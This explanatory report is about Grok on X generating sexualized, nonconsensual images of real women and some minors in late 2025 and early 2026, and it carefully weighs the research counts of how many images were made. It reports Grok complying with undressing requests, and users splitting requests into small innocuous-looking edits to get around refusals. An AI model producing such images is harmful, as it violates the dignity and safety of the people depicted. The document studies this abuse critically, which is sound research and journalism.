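# Chatbots built into social networks and the nonconsensual images of real people they produce

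## What are these chatbots, and how were such images made before them?

An embedded chatbot is an AI chatbot that people use inside a social network and whose output can appear there as a post or reply. The best-known example is Grok, which answers questions and makes pictures on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok and owns X. It has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. The older arrangement is a standalone image generator with its own site or app, where a picture stays private until the person who made it posts it elsewhere.

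Both chatbots and standalone tools can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual one. Researchers call AI-made sexualized depictions of a real person nonconsensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) when they are produced or shared without that person's consent. People had been making NSII with standalone tools for years before late December 2025, when X users began publicly asking Grok for it in very large numbers.

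Most public requests to Grok have nothing to do with nonconsensual images. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026, and Grok had generated an image in roughly one in forty of them. They cite earlier work by Mei and colleagues, who found that users mostly look things up, check claims and get into debates. Grok is a general-purpose service that some people abuse, unlike the sites that sell little besides digital undressing.

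### One exchange on X

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself at a party. Another user, the requester, replies to the post, tags Grok's account and asks for a version in which she wears something more revealing. Grok's account replies with the altered picture. The woman, who is the target, has taken no part in this, but the picture now appears under her post, where she, her followers and anyone else who opens the thread can see it. The requester does not have to upload anything, because the source photo (the ordinary picture that the generator alters) is already there.

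Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, described exchanges of this form for the technology site 404 Media. Sometimes Grok instead posted a link to a separate chat where it would generate the picture. A requester can also attach a photo from elsewhere or ask for a further change in a follow-up. Fontana and colleagues found that requesters often made their requests as a series of small edits to clothing, pose or setting, many of which would look innocuous on their own.

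Through most of 2025, any X user could do this. X has since limited image requests, and Hüseynzadə (2026) reported in *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* that by March 2026 only paying subscribers could use Grok under posts at all.

### How a model changes the clothes and keeps the face

The first deepfakes put a target's face on somebody else's body. Image-editing models instead keep the photograph of the target and generate the body.

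xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) described Aurora, the model the company was then introducing to generate Grok's images, as an autoregressive network. Aurora had learned to predict the next token from billions of examples of text and images. A token is a small unit of data, such as a fragment of a word or a numerical code for a piece of a picture. An autoregressive model builds an image one token at a time, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, by estimating which token is likely to come next given the tokens already in place and everything the user supplied. The other common design is diffusion. heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok* explained that a diffusion model starts from noise. The model then removes the noise in stages until a picture remains.

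For an edit, the user supplies two things, a source photo and a written instruction. The model then generates a whole new picture with both of them as context. No step in this process has to cut out the face and carry it across. The face survives because of training. xAI's announcement did not cover how Aurora learned to edit, but developers commonly train such models on pairs of pictures, one before a change and one after, with a sentence that describes the change. Training penalizes the model wherever its output strays from the "after" picture. In most pairs the face is the same in both, and so is the background. So the model learns that, for any area the instruction leaves alone, the best guess is whatever the source photo shows there, down to the spacing of the eyes and the direction of the light. (Some tools are blunter. They mark off one area, regenerate only that, and leave the other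 pixels untouched.)

The source photo gives the model very little information about the area it has been told to change. A photograph of a clothed woman doesn't record what is under her clothes, so the model generates a body based on those in its training pictures and matches it to her pose, build and skin tone. The resulting image combines an invented body with her real face. It reveals nothing private about her, but people who know her will still recognize her.

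The method needs only one photograph, so it works as well on a stranger with forty followers as on a film star. The person making the request doesn't have to name the target or even know who she is.

### What it took before

Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of making NSII into four steps. The maker first got hold of a capable tool, usually an undressing app or site or a specially adapted model. He then found a photograph of the target and uploaded it. The tool produced the fake in private. Finally, if the maker wanted anyone else to see it, he had to publish it elsewhere. Each step took skill, money or effort, and between the third and fourth steps the picture existed but had not yet reached anyone else.

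The sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 show that gap. They appear to have come from a Telegram group whose members used tools such as Microsoft's Designer, an ordinary image generator. The images reached X only afterwards, where one post drew more than 45 million views before it came down. People made the images with one company's product and spread them on another's. When Grok answers in a public thread, a single reply completes all four steps.

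The scheme slightly simplifies the history. Undressing bots on the messaging service Telegram had already brought the tool and the audience close together. One estimate put their monthly users at up to four million by October 2024. In South Korea that year, students and teachers discovered that people were using such bots on ordinary photos of them and sharing the results in large group chats. But the members of those chats had sought them out, and a fake posted in a Telegram chat does not appear under the target's own photograph, where her followers can see it.

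The techniques date to 2017, when a Reddit user began posting celebrity face-swap pornography and gave the genre its name, "deepfake", from "deep learning" and "fake". Making one then required many pictures or video frames of the target's face, a computer able to train a model on them, and some patience. Reddit shut the forum in early 2018. MrDeepFakes opened the same year and became the best-known website for this material. Members used its message board to discuss technique and take paid orders for custom videos. At its peak in 2023, the site held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, cited in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

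Undressing apps, also called nudifiers, removed most of the work of making these images. The user uploads one clothed photo and receives a nude. Gibson and colleagues studied 20 popular sites, and Williams studied 29 apps. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, many of the sites were aimed specifically at pictures of women, and the apps' design, marketing and pricing encouraged users to make NSII. These tools brought the practice into schools. In 2023 boys in a Spanish town used one called ClothOff to make fakes of at least 20 local girls aged 11 to 17, and students at a New Jersey high school used it on classmates, with photos taken from social media. Such images of minors belong to a separate and graver legal category, child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

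MrDeepFakes closed on May 4, 2025. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had stopped working with them. Within days, several news organizations published a joint investigation into who ran the site. The trade continued, and in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized twelve websites that hosted such imagery.

People who have followed this history differ somewhat on how new Grok is, but their views are compatible. In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), a reporter who had covered the subject since before the word "deepfake" existed called the events on X "an escalation of the way it's always been". The reporter was referring to motives and attitudes, which have changed little since 2017. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse,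 was talking about the technology when he told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform.

### Sexualized images and intimate images

Two terms that sound alike need keeping apart, because researchers mostly count one thing and legislators mostly regulate another.

A sexualized image is any picture that shows someone in a sexual way. When CCDH counted the sexualized images Grok had produced, Conger and colleagues report, it included pictures of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The term "intimate image" is narrower and usually requires nudity or a sexual act. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images, including those made with AI. British law also makes it an offence to create, or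 ask someone else to create, a "purported intimate image" of another person without consent. Each law defines these images differently, so a picture may be covered in one country but not in another.

A count of sexualized images is not a count of crimes, or even of victims. CCDH would count a photograph of a woman in office clothes that a chatbot had altered to show her in a bikini. A prosecutor might have no case under a statute that requires nudity, although the woman's objection to the picture is the same either way. CCDH would also count a swimwear picture that a model had asked Grok to make of herself, because its criteria, as the Times gives them, don't consider consent.

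NSII lies between the two. It requires a real person and a lack of consent, but it can include pictures that stop short of nudity. This makes it the right category for the harm, but a hard one to apply. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, three of the researchers independently labeled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement on whether a user had asked for NSII was respectable but well short of unanimous, at 0.725 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed over whether a picture was intimate, and sometimes over whether it showed a real person. They could only infer consent, mainly from whether the requester wrote about the person in the photo as "me" or as somebody else.

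### How Grok came to make pictures in public

Grok began as a text chatbot. xAI offered it to a limited number of US users in November 2023 and promised in *Announcing Grok* that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". TechCrunch reported that it became available that December to X's Premium Plus subscribers, who paid $16 a month.

Grok gained image generation in August 2024. In *Grok-2 Beta Release*, xAI said it was testing FLUX.1, an image model from Black Forest Labs, with paying X users. Fortune (2024) attributed the new version's appeal to an apparently deliberate lack of substantial guardrails. In December 2024, xAI replaced FLUX.1 with its own model, Aurora, and, as PPC Land reported, made Grok free for all X users, within usage limits.

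Users could alter a stranger's photo in public only after two more features arrived in March 2025. Early that month, X users found that they could tag Grok in a post or reply and get an answer in the thread, as heise online reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Around March 22, judging by a post that Social Media Today reproduced, Grok began to edit pictures from a written description. The Decoder noticed an "Edit Image" button on X and in the iPhone app, but no official announcement from xAI. Both features have many innocent uses, but together they made the exchange at the party possible.

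The abuse made the news after about six weeks. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed that users were getting Grok to undress women in replies to their photos, and Maiberg published the story on May 6, 2025, two days after MrDeepFakes went offline. Grok produced images of women in bikinis or lingerie but refused requests for full nudity. This safeguard roughly separated intimate images from sexualized ones, and most of the images it allowed were sexualized ones, which statutes cover least.

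The numbers were still small. Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* described dozens of users and a trend that seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme challenged Grok about it on X, the chatbot's reply described "a gap in our safeguards" and said that policy would be reviewed. A chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what its maker knew or intended, and X had not answered 404 Media's request for comment. Grok started refusing such requests after the story ran, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

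That summer xAI moved the other way with Grok Imagine, a separate product that generated pictures and short videos and had a "spicy" mode for nudity and sexual content. RAINN, the largest US organization against sexual violence, objected to the mode in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It quoted Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who had received topless videos of Taylor Swift on first using the tool, without asking for nudity. Imagine delivered its output to the user in private, as a standalone tool does, whereas the requests that flooded X at the end of December went to Grok's public account.

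## What happened on X, and how many images were made?

In late December 2025, nine months after introducing its first "Edit Image" button, X released a new one that let users alter pictures on the platform, and many people began complaining about images that undressed women and children, DW reported. Requests to Grok's public account were also rising. *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), published by Copyleaks, a firm that sells software for detecting AI-made images, traced the trend to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves to use as marketing. Almost immediately, other users began making the same requests about women who had given no sign of consent.

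On December 28, Grok shared a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing. It later estimated their ages at 12 to 16 in an "apology" that, as Gizmodo pointed out, a user had prompted it to write. xAI itself had issued no apology, and it replied to Gizmodo's questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to those posts. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 through January 8, about fourteen times as many. But Copyleaks was already describing a two-day-old trend on December 31, so Musk can at most have amplified it.

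Elon Musk at first treated the edits as a joke, answering bikini pictures of famous people with laugh-cry emojis on January 2, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). By the end of that day, French ministers had alerted prosecutors and the Indian government had given X an ultimatum, Fortune (2026) reported. On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." A spokesperson for X repeated this and said that the company removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement where necessary. This position makes the requester responsible for the picture and covers only illegal pictures, and many of the bikini edits were not clearly illegal. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement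 in the platform's history and did not mention the images.

On January 8 or 9 (sources differ), X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. On January 14, Musk denied knowing of any nude pictures of minors that Grok had made and put the number at "literally zero". Later that day, X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

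Musk's denial covers only nudity, but most of the sexualized pictures of children that researchers had found on X showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes. His denial is harder to reconcile with what people were making on Grok's own website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, notes that the group and Wired had reported on January 7 that people were using the site to make fully explicit pornography. AI Forensics also gave French regulators material that appeared to depict minors.

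### The first counts

Neither X nor xAI published figures, so everyone who tried to count the images had to do it from outside the companies. The earliest attempts quickly examined only a small part of the images.

On December 31, Copyleaks staff browsed the public photo tab of Grok's account. They counted an image if it seemed to show a real woman, if the user had asked for a sexualized change to her clothes, body or pose, and if they saw "no clear indication of consent". They estimated roughly one such image a minute and called that estimate conservative. Copyleaks did not report how long the review lasted or how many images its staff viewed, so a margin of error can't be calculated. The firm also had a newly launched detector to sell. But its criteria come closer to NSII than those of any other count from the first weeks.

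Reuters journalists reviewed the public requests made to Grok during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on January 2. They found 102 attempts to have Grok edit a photograph to put the person in it in a bikini. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, sometimes by stripping a woman only to her underwear. The figure of 102 therefore counts requests, fewer than three in ten of which had a confirmed result. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a count made that evening would have found far fewer. Reuters did not extrapolate from its figure and said it could not determine the full extent of the surge.

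A third early figure traveled furthest. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Bloomberg published her count, and The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) carried the full text. (Some later retellings turned the hourly figure into a daily one, which understates it 24-fold.)

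Oh compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such material, which "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". Dividing 6,700 by 79 gives about 85, which is the source of the common claim that Grok produced 84 times as much as the top five deepfake sites together. It is unclear whether 79 is the total for the five sites or the average for each. TechSpot took it as the total, but if it is the average, the ratio falls to about 17. The comparison also uses a broader category for Grok, which includes merely suggestive pictures, than for the other sites. Grok was certainly far ahead of them, but I would not rely on the figure of 84.

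Oh also estimated that 85% of all Grok's images were sexualized. If that share was the same during the 24 hours she studied, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total. The total that Conger and colleagues used averages about 20,400 an hour from December 31 to January 8. Unless January 5 and 6 were unusually quiet, Oh's data missed more than half of the images, and her hourly figure is too low.

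The Centre for Information Resilience, a British nonprofit, took another snapshot on January 7. Its paper, *Grok’d*, analyzed 1,625 requests, all for abusive images, so the sample can show what abusers asked for but not what share of all requests were abusive.

### The larger samples

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, was the first analysis of a large sample. It covered 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1 for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud collected the images without filtering for content and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label each one by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent sex and age, whether the person wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether the person was a recognizable public figure. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.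 A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

The model classified 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Some looked younger than five. This group includes people who looked exactly 18 and children in ordinary clothes, so the 2% is not a count of sexualized images of minors. Bouchaud reviewed the group by hand and found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, but still an alarming number for a week's output of a mainstream product.

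Conger and colleagues estimated the number of sexualized images of women from a total and a share. The total, 4.4 million images in nine days, came from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. To estimate the share, they used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images from January 1 through 7. One picked out the images that contained women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. Reporters then reviewed a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualized images of women, an estimate they described as conservative. Applied to the total, that share gives 1.8 million images.

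CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted from December 29 through January 8. It classified the sample using an AI tool and some manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH classed 12,995 of the images (65%) as sexualized and 101 as sexualized images of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling these counts up to the full total gives estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

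Both estimates are reported more precisely than the data support. Because the sample is so large, sampling error adds an uncertainty of only about 30,000 to the three million, and classifier errors could easily matter more. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for any errors a model or a reviewer makes in telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

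Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH for that reason can compare its figures with those of the Times, whose reporters worked separately and used a different method. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's figure for women alone as almost two million, close to the Times's 1.8 million.

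### A sample from February and March

All of these counts come from a few frantic days, and most were made by classifying images without considering what the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues took a slower approach and looked for conversations in which someone had asked for NSII and Grok had supplied it.

The researchers first asked X for data in late 2025, under a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that lets researchers request access to public data. X declined, so they set up ten accounts solely for data collection, and each visited the page that lists Grok's replies at random times of day. Every visit returned about twenty of the most recent conversations. At up to 3,000 visits a day, this produced some 60,000 conversations daily from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and 2,039,067 in all. The result approximates a random sample of Grok's public activity. Because it isn't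 a complete record, it can't be used to count all the images Grok made.

Grok generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations. Users or X had deleted the images in 1,436 of these before the researchers analyzed them, leaving 50,041 conversations.

The team used Qwen3.5, an openly available model that can process text and images together, to check whether the user in each of these conversations had explicitly asked for NSII and, by comparing the pictures before and after, whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One researcher then reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526. The team used a single reviewer to limit the number of people exposed to the material.

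Those 1,526 conversations are 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of them, the requester wrote as though they were the person in the photo, so that person may well have agreed. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only whether those 57 are counted, and the real uncertainty is wider.

Part of that uncertainty comes from the 1,436 missing pictures. X may have removed some of them because they were abusive. Even if all of them had been NSII, the share would stay below 6%.

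Cases that Qwen3.5 missed are a bigger worry, because nobody reviewed the conversations it didn't flag. The researchers tested the model on the 200 conversations that three of them had labeled by hand, half of which it had flagged. It caught about 98% of the cases that a majority of the three recognized, which the team took as a sign that it missed very little. But in the full data, unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by about 18 to 1. The 98% figure corresponds to roughly one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations in the test. At that rate, the 47,000 or so unflagged conversations in the full data would contain another 470 cases, enough to raise the share to about 4%. One miss is far too few to estimate a rate reliably, so the true share could be close to 3% or well above 4%.

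The figure also depends on a small number of people. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone who had Grok make an image. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth. The daily share mostly stayed in the low single digits, but it passed 4% on several days and once went slightly above 6%. Suspending a few of the most active accounts could have changed the average noticeably.

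### Putting the counts on one scale

Some of these figures are rates, some are totals, and others are shares of all the images Grok made. The table gives the rates and totals as images per hour and lists the shares separately. A dash means the figure can't be calculated from that count.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Per hour | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | December 31, brief review | Sexualized edits of seemingly real women, no sign of consent | About 60 | – |
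| Reuters | January 2, ten minutes | Requests to put someone in a bikini | 612 requests, at least 168 fully or partly granted | – |
| Oh, in The Star | January 5–6, 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 | 85% |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | – | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualized images of women | About 8,300 | 41% |
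| CCDH, in The Decoder | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | About 11,400 | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | Conversations with an explicit request for NSII that Grok granted | – | 2.94–3.05% |

The hourly figures range from 60 to 11,400, mostly because the groups could see different amounts of the traffic. Copyleaks and Reuters relied on people looking at what X would show them, while The Times and CCDH used totals for the whole account. Reuters found about ten bikini requests a minute while Grok was posting an average of about 340 images a minute. Either the reporters saw only a small part of the public requests, or most users were asking for something other than a bikini. The shares in the last column make the first explanation seem more likely. The Reuters hourly figure is also a rough extrapolation from ten minutes and is best read as a minimum.

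Timing also matters because Copyleaks looked at Grok's images on the day the surge began. Over the previous nine days, Grok's account had averaged only about 1,400 images an hour, sexual or otherwise, so a figure of thousands an hour would have been impossible before then.

Much of the difference between the shares of 41%, 53% and 65% disappears when all three refer to women. Conger and colleagues' 41% already counts only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, which reduces the 53% to 43%. CCDH's "almost two million" women out of 4.6 million images is also about 43%. The three groups used different classifiers and their dates only partly overlap, so their agreement to within a few percentage points is the best reason to trust the large estimates. That agreement doesn't extend to the rest of CCDH's three million, about a million images that presumably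 show mostly men. Bouchaud's sample would suggest only about half as many. CCDH's wider definition, which is not limited to revealing clothes, may explain some of the gap.

The difference between CCDH's 65% and the 3% from February and March does not show that abuse fell by 95%. CCDH counted swimwear pictures regardless of consent, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for NSII. Their data also begin more than a month after X restricted the feature, and they say they cannot tell whether the share rose or fell because they have no comparable earlier sample. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is from AI Forensics, which found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images around New Year and in fewer than 10% on January 13 and 14.

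Shares also don't show changes in volume. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year, at least a quarter were requests for images. By February and March, Grok generated an image in only about 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. That is about a tenfold drop, though the measures differ slightly because Grok does not grant every request. The confirmed NSII cases make up about one in 1,300 of all public conversations with Grok, including those about football scores and politics.

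The image counts include each edit as a separate picture, so if one person requests a dozen edits of the same woman, they count as a dozen pictures. The counts exclude anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### What the counts can say about consent

No count in the table establishes that the people depicted had not consented, and the large counts were not designed to. Conger and colleagues and CCDH both classified pictures by what the pictures showed. CCDH did not look at the prompts. *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, published by Engadget, noted that CCDH therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had invented from a written description. Space Daily also reported that CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent. Headlines that called all three million "nonconsensual" or "deepfakes"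 went beyond the data. Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour has the same weakness, although Bloomberg introduced it with a sentence about people "non-consensually undressed by AI".

Other researchers inferred consent, or its absence, from context. Copyleaks looked for signs of consent and counted the pictures where it found none, but a woman may have agreed somewhere that its reviewers didn't see. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. That fits with strangers altering other people's photos. But the figures cover all mentions of Grok, including requests for a fact-check, and someone replying to another user's post may attach a picture of himself.

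Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring consent because they read the requests. In 96% of their cases, the requester referred to the person in the picture as someone else. They call this a proxy. A man may ask for a picture of his girlfriend with her consent, and someone who writes "put me in a bikini" may be using a stranger's photo.

Lack of consent is established only where the person pictured has said so. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that users had Grok strip her to a bikini in a New Year's Eve photo, and that her protest on X led more users to do the same. Interviews like hers prove that the abuse happened but can't show how common it was. A child cannot consent to a sexualized picture, so the doubt in those cases is about the subject's age and whether the picture shows a real child.

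The number of nonconsensual images from those weeks is therefore unknown, but it was very probably large. If only one in ten of the 1.8 million images of women in the Times estimate was an edit of a real woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. MrDeepFakes had 43,000 videos at its peak, though the two counts are not equivalent because a video takes more work to make than a still. One in ten is also a low guess, since the words that stood out in requests to Grok during that period included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

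## How does building the generator into the network change speed and reach?

Researchers can estimate how many images Grok posted around New Year, but the harm also depends on how many people saw them. The total audience for a tool's abusive images is the product of three numbers:

total views = requests × share granted × average views per image

Here "requests" means requests for NSII, and the share granted is the fraction of them for which the tool produces a picture. The average has to include pictures that the requester never publishes, which count as zero. Building the generator into a network can greatly raise the number of requests and the average, but its effect on the share granted is less clear.

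### From the photo to the audience

A requester on X needs only a few seconds because the source photo is already in the post he is replying to. This gives him less time to lose interest or reconsider, so the number of requests goes up. Replying is also the normal way to use Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 79.8% of requests in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with the chatbot from March to May 2025 were replies in existing threads.

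Grok replies quickly, with a median response time of 2.68 minutes in that sample. *Fact-check?* (2026), a later study of users who asked Grok to verify posts, found a median of 59 seconds. Both figures come mostly or entirely from text answers. Images may take longer, but probably still minutes at most.

When the picture is ready, Grok's account posts it. AI Forensics notes that images Grok generates on X are public by default. This raises the average number of views per image, because every picture gets at least some. It also means that someone who would never have uploaded a fake of a classmate can publish one without uploading it himself.

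When someone replies in a thread, X normally notifies the people in it, so the target may be among the first to see the picture. Her followers may add few views, but many of them know her.

Two further links are harder to establish. Anyone who reads the thread sees both the request and the result, and so learns that Grok will do this and how to ask, which should lead to more requests. If a picture gets a lot of attention, X's ranking systems, which select and order the posts in people's feeds, may also show it to people who don't follow anyone involved.

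The share of requests granted depends mainly on the safeguards the company has chosen, whether or not the tool is built into a social network. But publicity can lower that share, because journalists, regulators and the company itself can all see what the tool is producing. Some abusers understood this. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, repeated a complaint that 404 Media had found on Telegram, in which a user said that people making requests under girls' posts were going to ruin Grok for everyone else and should stick to private groups.

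### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are hypothetical. They show how the factors combine and are not estimates for any real tool.

| | Standalone tool | Embedded chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share granted | 80% | 60% |
| Images made | 800 | 3,000 |
| Images published | 40 (one in 20) | 3,000 (all) |
| Views per published image | 500 | 50 |
| Average views per image made | 25 | 50 |
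| Total views | 20,000 | 150,000 |

The embedded chatbot refuses a larger share of requests than the standalone tool, and each picture it publishes gets a tenth as many views. Its total views are still 7.5 times as high, because it receives five times as many requests and publishes everything it makes. If a better filter cut the share of requests it grants from 60% to 6%, its total would fall to 15,000 views, below the standalone tool's.

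A single picture could also change the example's result. If one of the 40 pictures from the standalone tool drew 45 million views, as a picture from such a tool has done, it would outweigh everything else in the table.

### Taylor Swift, January 2024

The sexual images of Swift reached X from Telegram and the message board 4chan, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. The post with more than 45 million views came from a verified user. It drew 24,000 reposts and hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks, according to The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.

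Most later accounts use the figure of 47 million views. ABC News' *Pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift emerged on social media* credited it to The New York Times, and an AFP report in The Japan Times (2024) gave the same number. This figure is probably a slightly later reading of the same post's view counter. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gave a much lower count, over 27 million views and 260,000 likes, which may come from an earlier reading or a different post.

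The Verge reported that the post stayed up for about 17 hours, a figure AFP repeated from US media. NBC reported that X suspended the account after 19 hours. Over either period, the higher view counts average well over two million an hour.

Removing the post did not stop the images from spreading. As people discussed it, other accounts reposted the pictures and new fakes appeared. "Taylor Swift AI" became a trending topic in some regions, so X was directing people to the images through its own list of popular subjects. X later blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days.

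An image can reach tens of millions of people without a generator inside the network if the target is very famous, one person is willing to upload it and the platform is slow to act. But most targets of NSII are not famous, and a fake of an unknown woman posted by a stranger would normally reach few people. The embedded chatbot matters most in her case, because it puts the picture in front of the few hundred people who know her.

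### How many people see a Grok reply?

Nobody appears to have published view or repost counts for Grok's sexualized images as a group. Fontana and colleagues, who had the best sample, acknowledge that they did not measure resharing. They also did not follow what happened to victims after the images were posted. The available evidence on reach comes from studies of Grok's replies in general.

The typical reply gets very little attention. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 impressions (appearances on a screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. They concluded that the person who asked is usually the main reader, and attributed this to the replies' position deep inside threads that casual readers don't open. Timing probably contributes, since the median request came more than five hours after the thread began, when many of the original post's readers had moved on.

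AI Forensics wrote that Grok's output on X is "one click from 500+ million users". That fairly describes the potential audience, but a median of 44 impressions suggests that almost none of those users see a typical output.

On average, Grok's replies received fewer likes than human replies but almost as many reposts. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, leaving out the post at the top of each thread. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes and 3.74 reposts, against 54.5 and 4.00 for human replies.

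A median of zero likes and a mean of nearly 39 are compatible if a small number of replies collect most of the likes, though the two groups also sampled differently, which may account for part of the gap. NBC's figures for the Swift post show roughly one like for every hundred views. If Grok's replies drew likes at that rate, 38.8 likes would correspond to about 4,000 views, some 90 times the median number of views. This conversion is crude, but it shows why the median is the wrong number to multiply by when estimating total views. The total depends on the few pictures that spread widely, which the median doesn't reflect.

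The median still gives a minimum for total views, because at least half of all replies get the median number of views or more. If the median was also 44 for the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that Conger and colleagues estimated for nine days around New Year, then at least 900,000 images had 44 or more views each, for a total of at least about 40 million. That is close to the number of views the single Swift post received, but spread across many more images. The true total could be many times higher.

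The floor depends on an assumption that may be wrong in either direction. Bobek and colleagues' data are from the first months after Grok began answering in threads, and most of the replies were text. A sexualized picture of someone people know may attract far more attention than an answer about a football transfer. But users or X may have deleted some of the pictures within an hour or two, and the researchers left out exchanges where either post had disappeared.

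An impression count also doesn't show who saw the image. If a woman's colleagues follow her account, 44 views could be worse for her than 4,000 from strangers.

### Do people copy the requests they see?

The trend seems to have grown at first by imitation. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests of this kind. The earliest recent one it found that Grok had granted was from December 17, 2025. The number rose on December 27, when one user made several requests under other people's pictures, and by December 30 there were hundreds. A search finds only what is still online, so the trend may have started earlier.

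Copying would also explain how the practice spread from adult-content creators, who used their own photos, to people who used photos of other women. According to Indicator, creators were still requesting edits of themselves in the second week of January, by then to profit from the attention. Those posts were consensual, but they also demonstrated the feature to everyone who saw them.

Other things changed during the same days. X had just released its new editing button, Musk shared his bikini picture, and news coverage condemning the trend was also making people aware of it. Any of these could have caused a steep rise even if no users learned from a thread.

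The wording of the requests is a second kind of evidence. CIR, the British nonprofit that took a snapshot on January 7, gathered its requests from one hour of posts. More than half contained similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical, as if users had copied and pasted them. CIR thought the repetition in requests about men suggested coordinated harassment, in which a group targets one person. But CIR had to search by keyword, which selects for similar wording, and there are few short ways to ask for a bikini. One user pasting the same line under 30 photos would also produce this pattern, and Fontana and colleagues later found that a few very active users made a large share of the requests.

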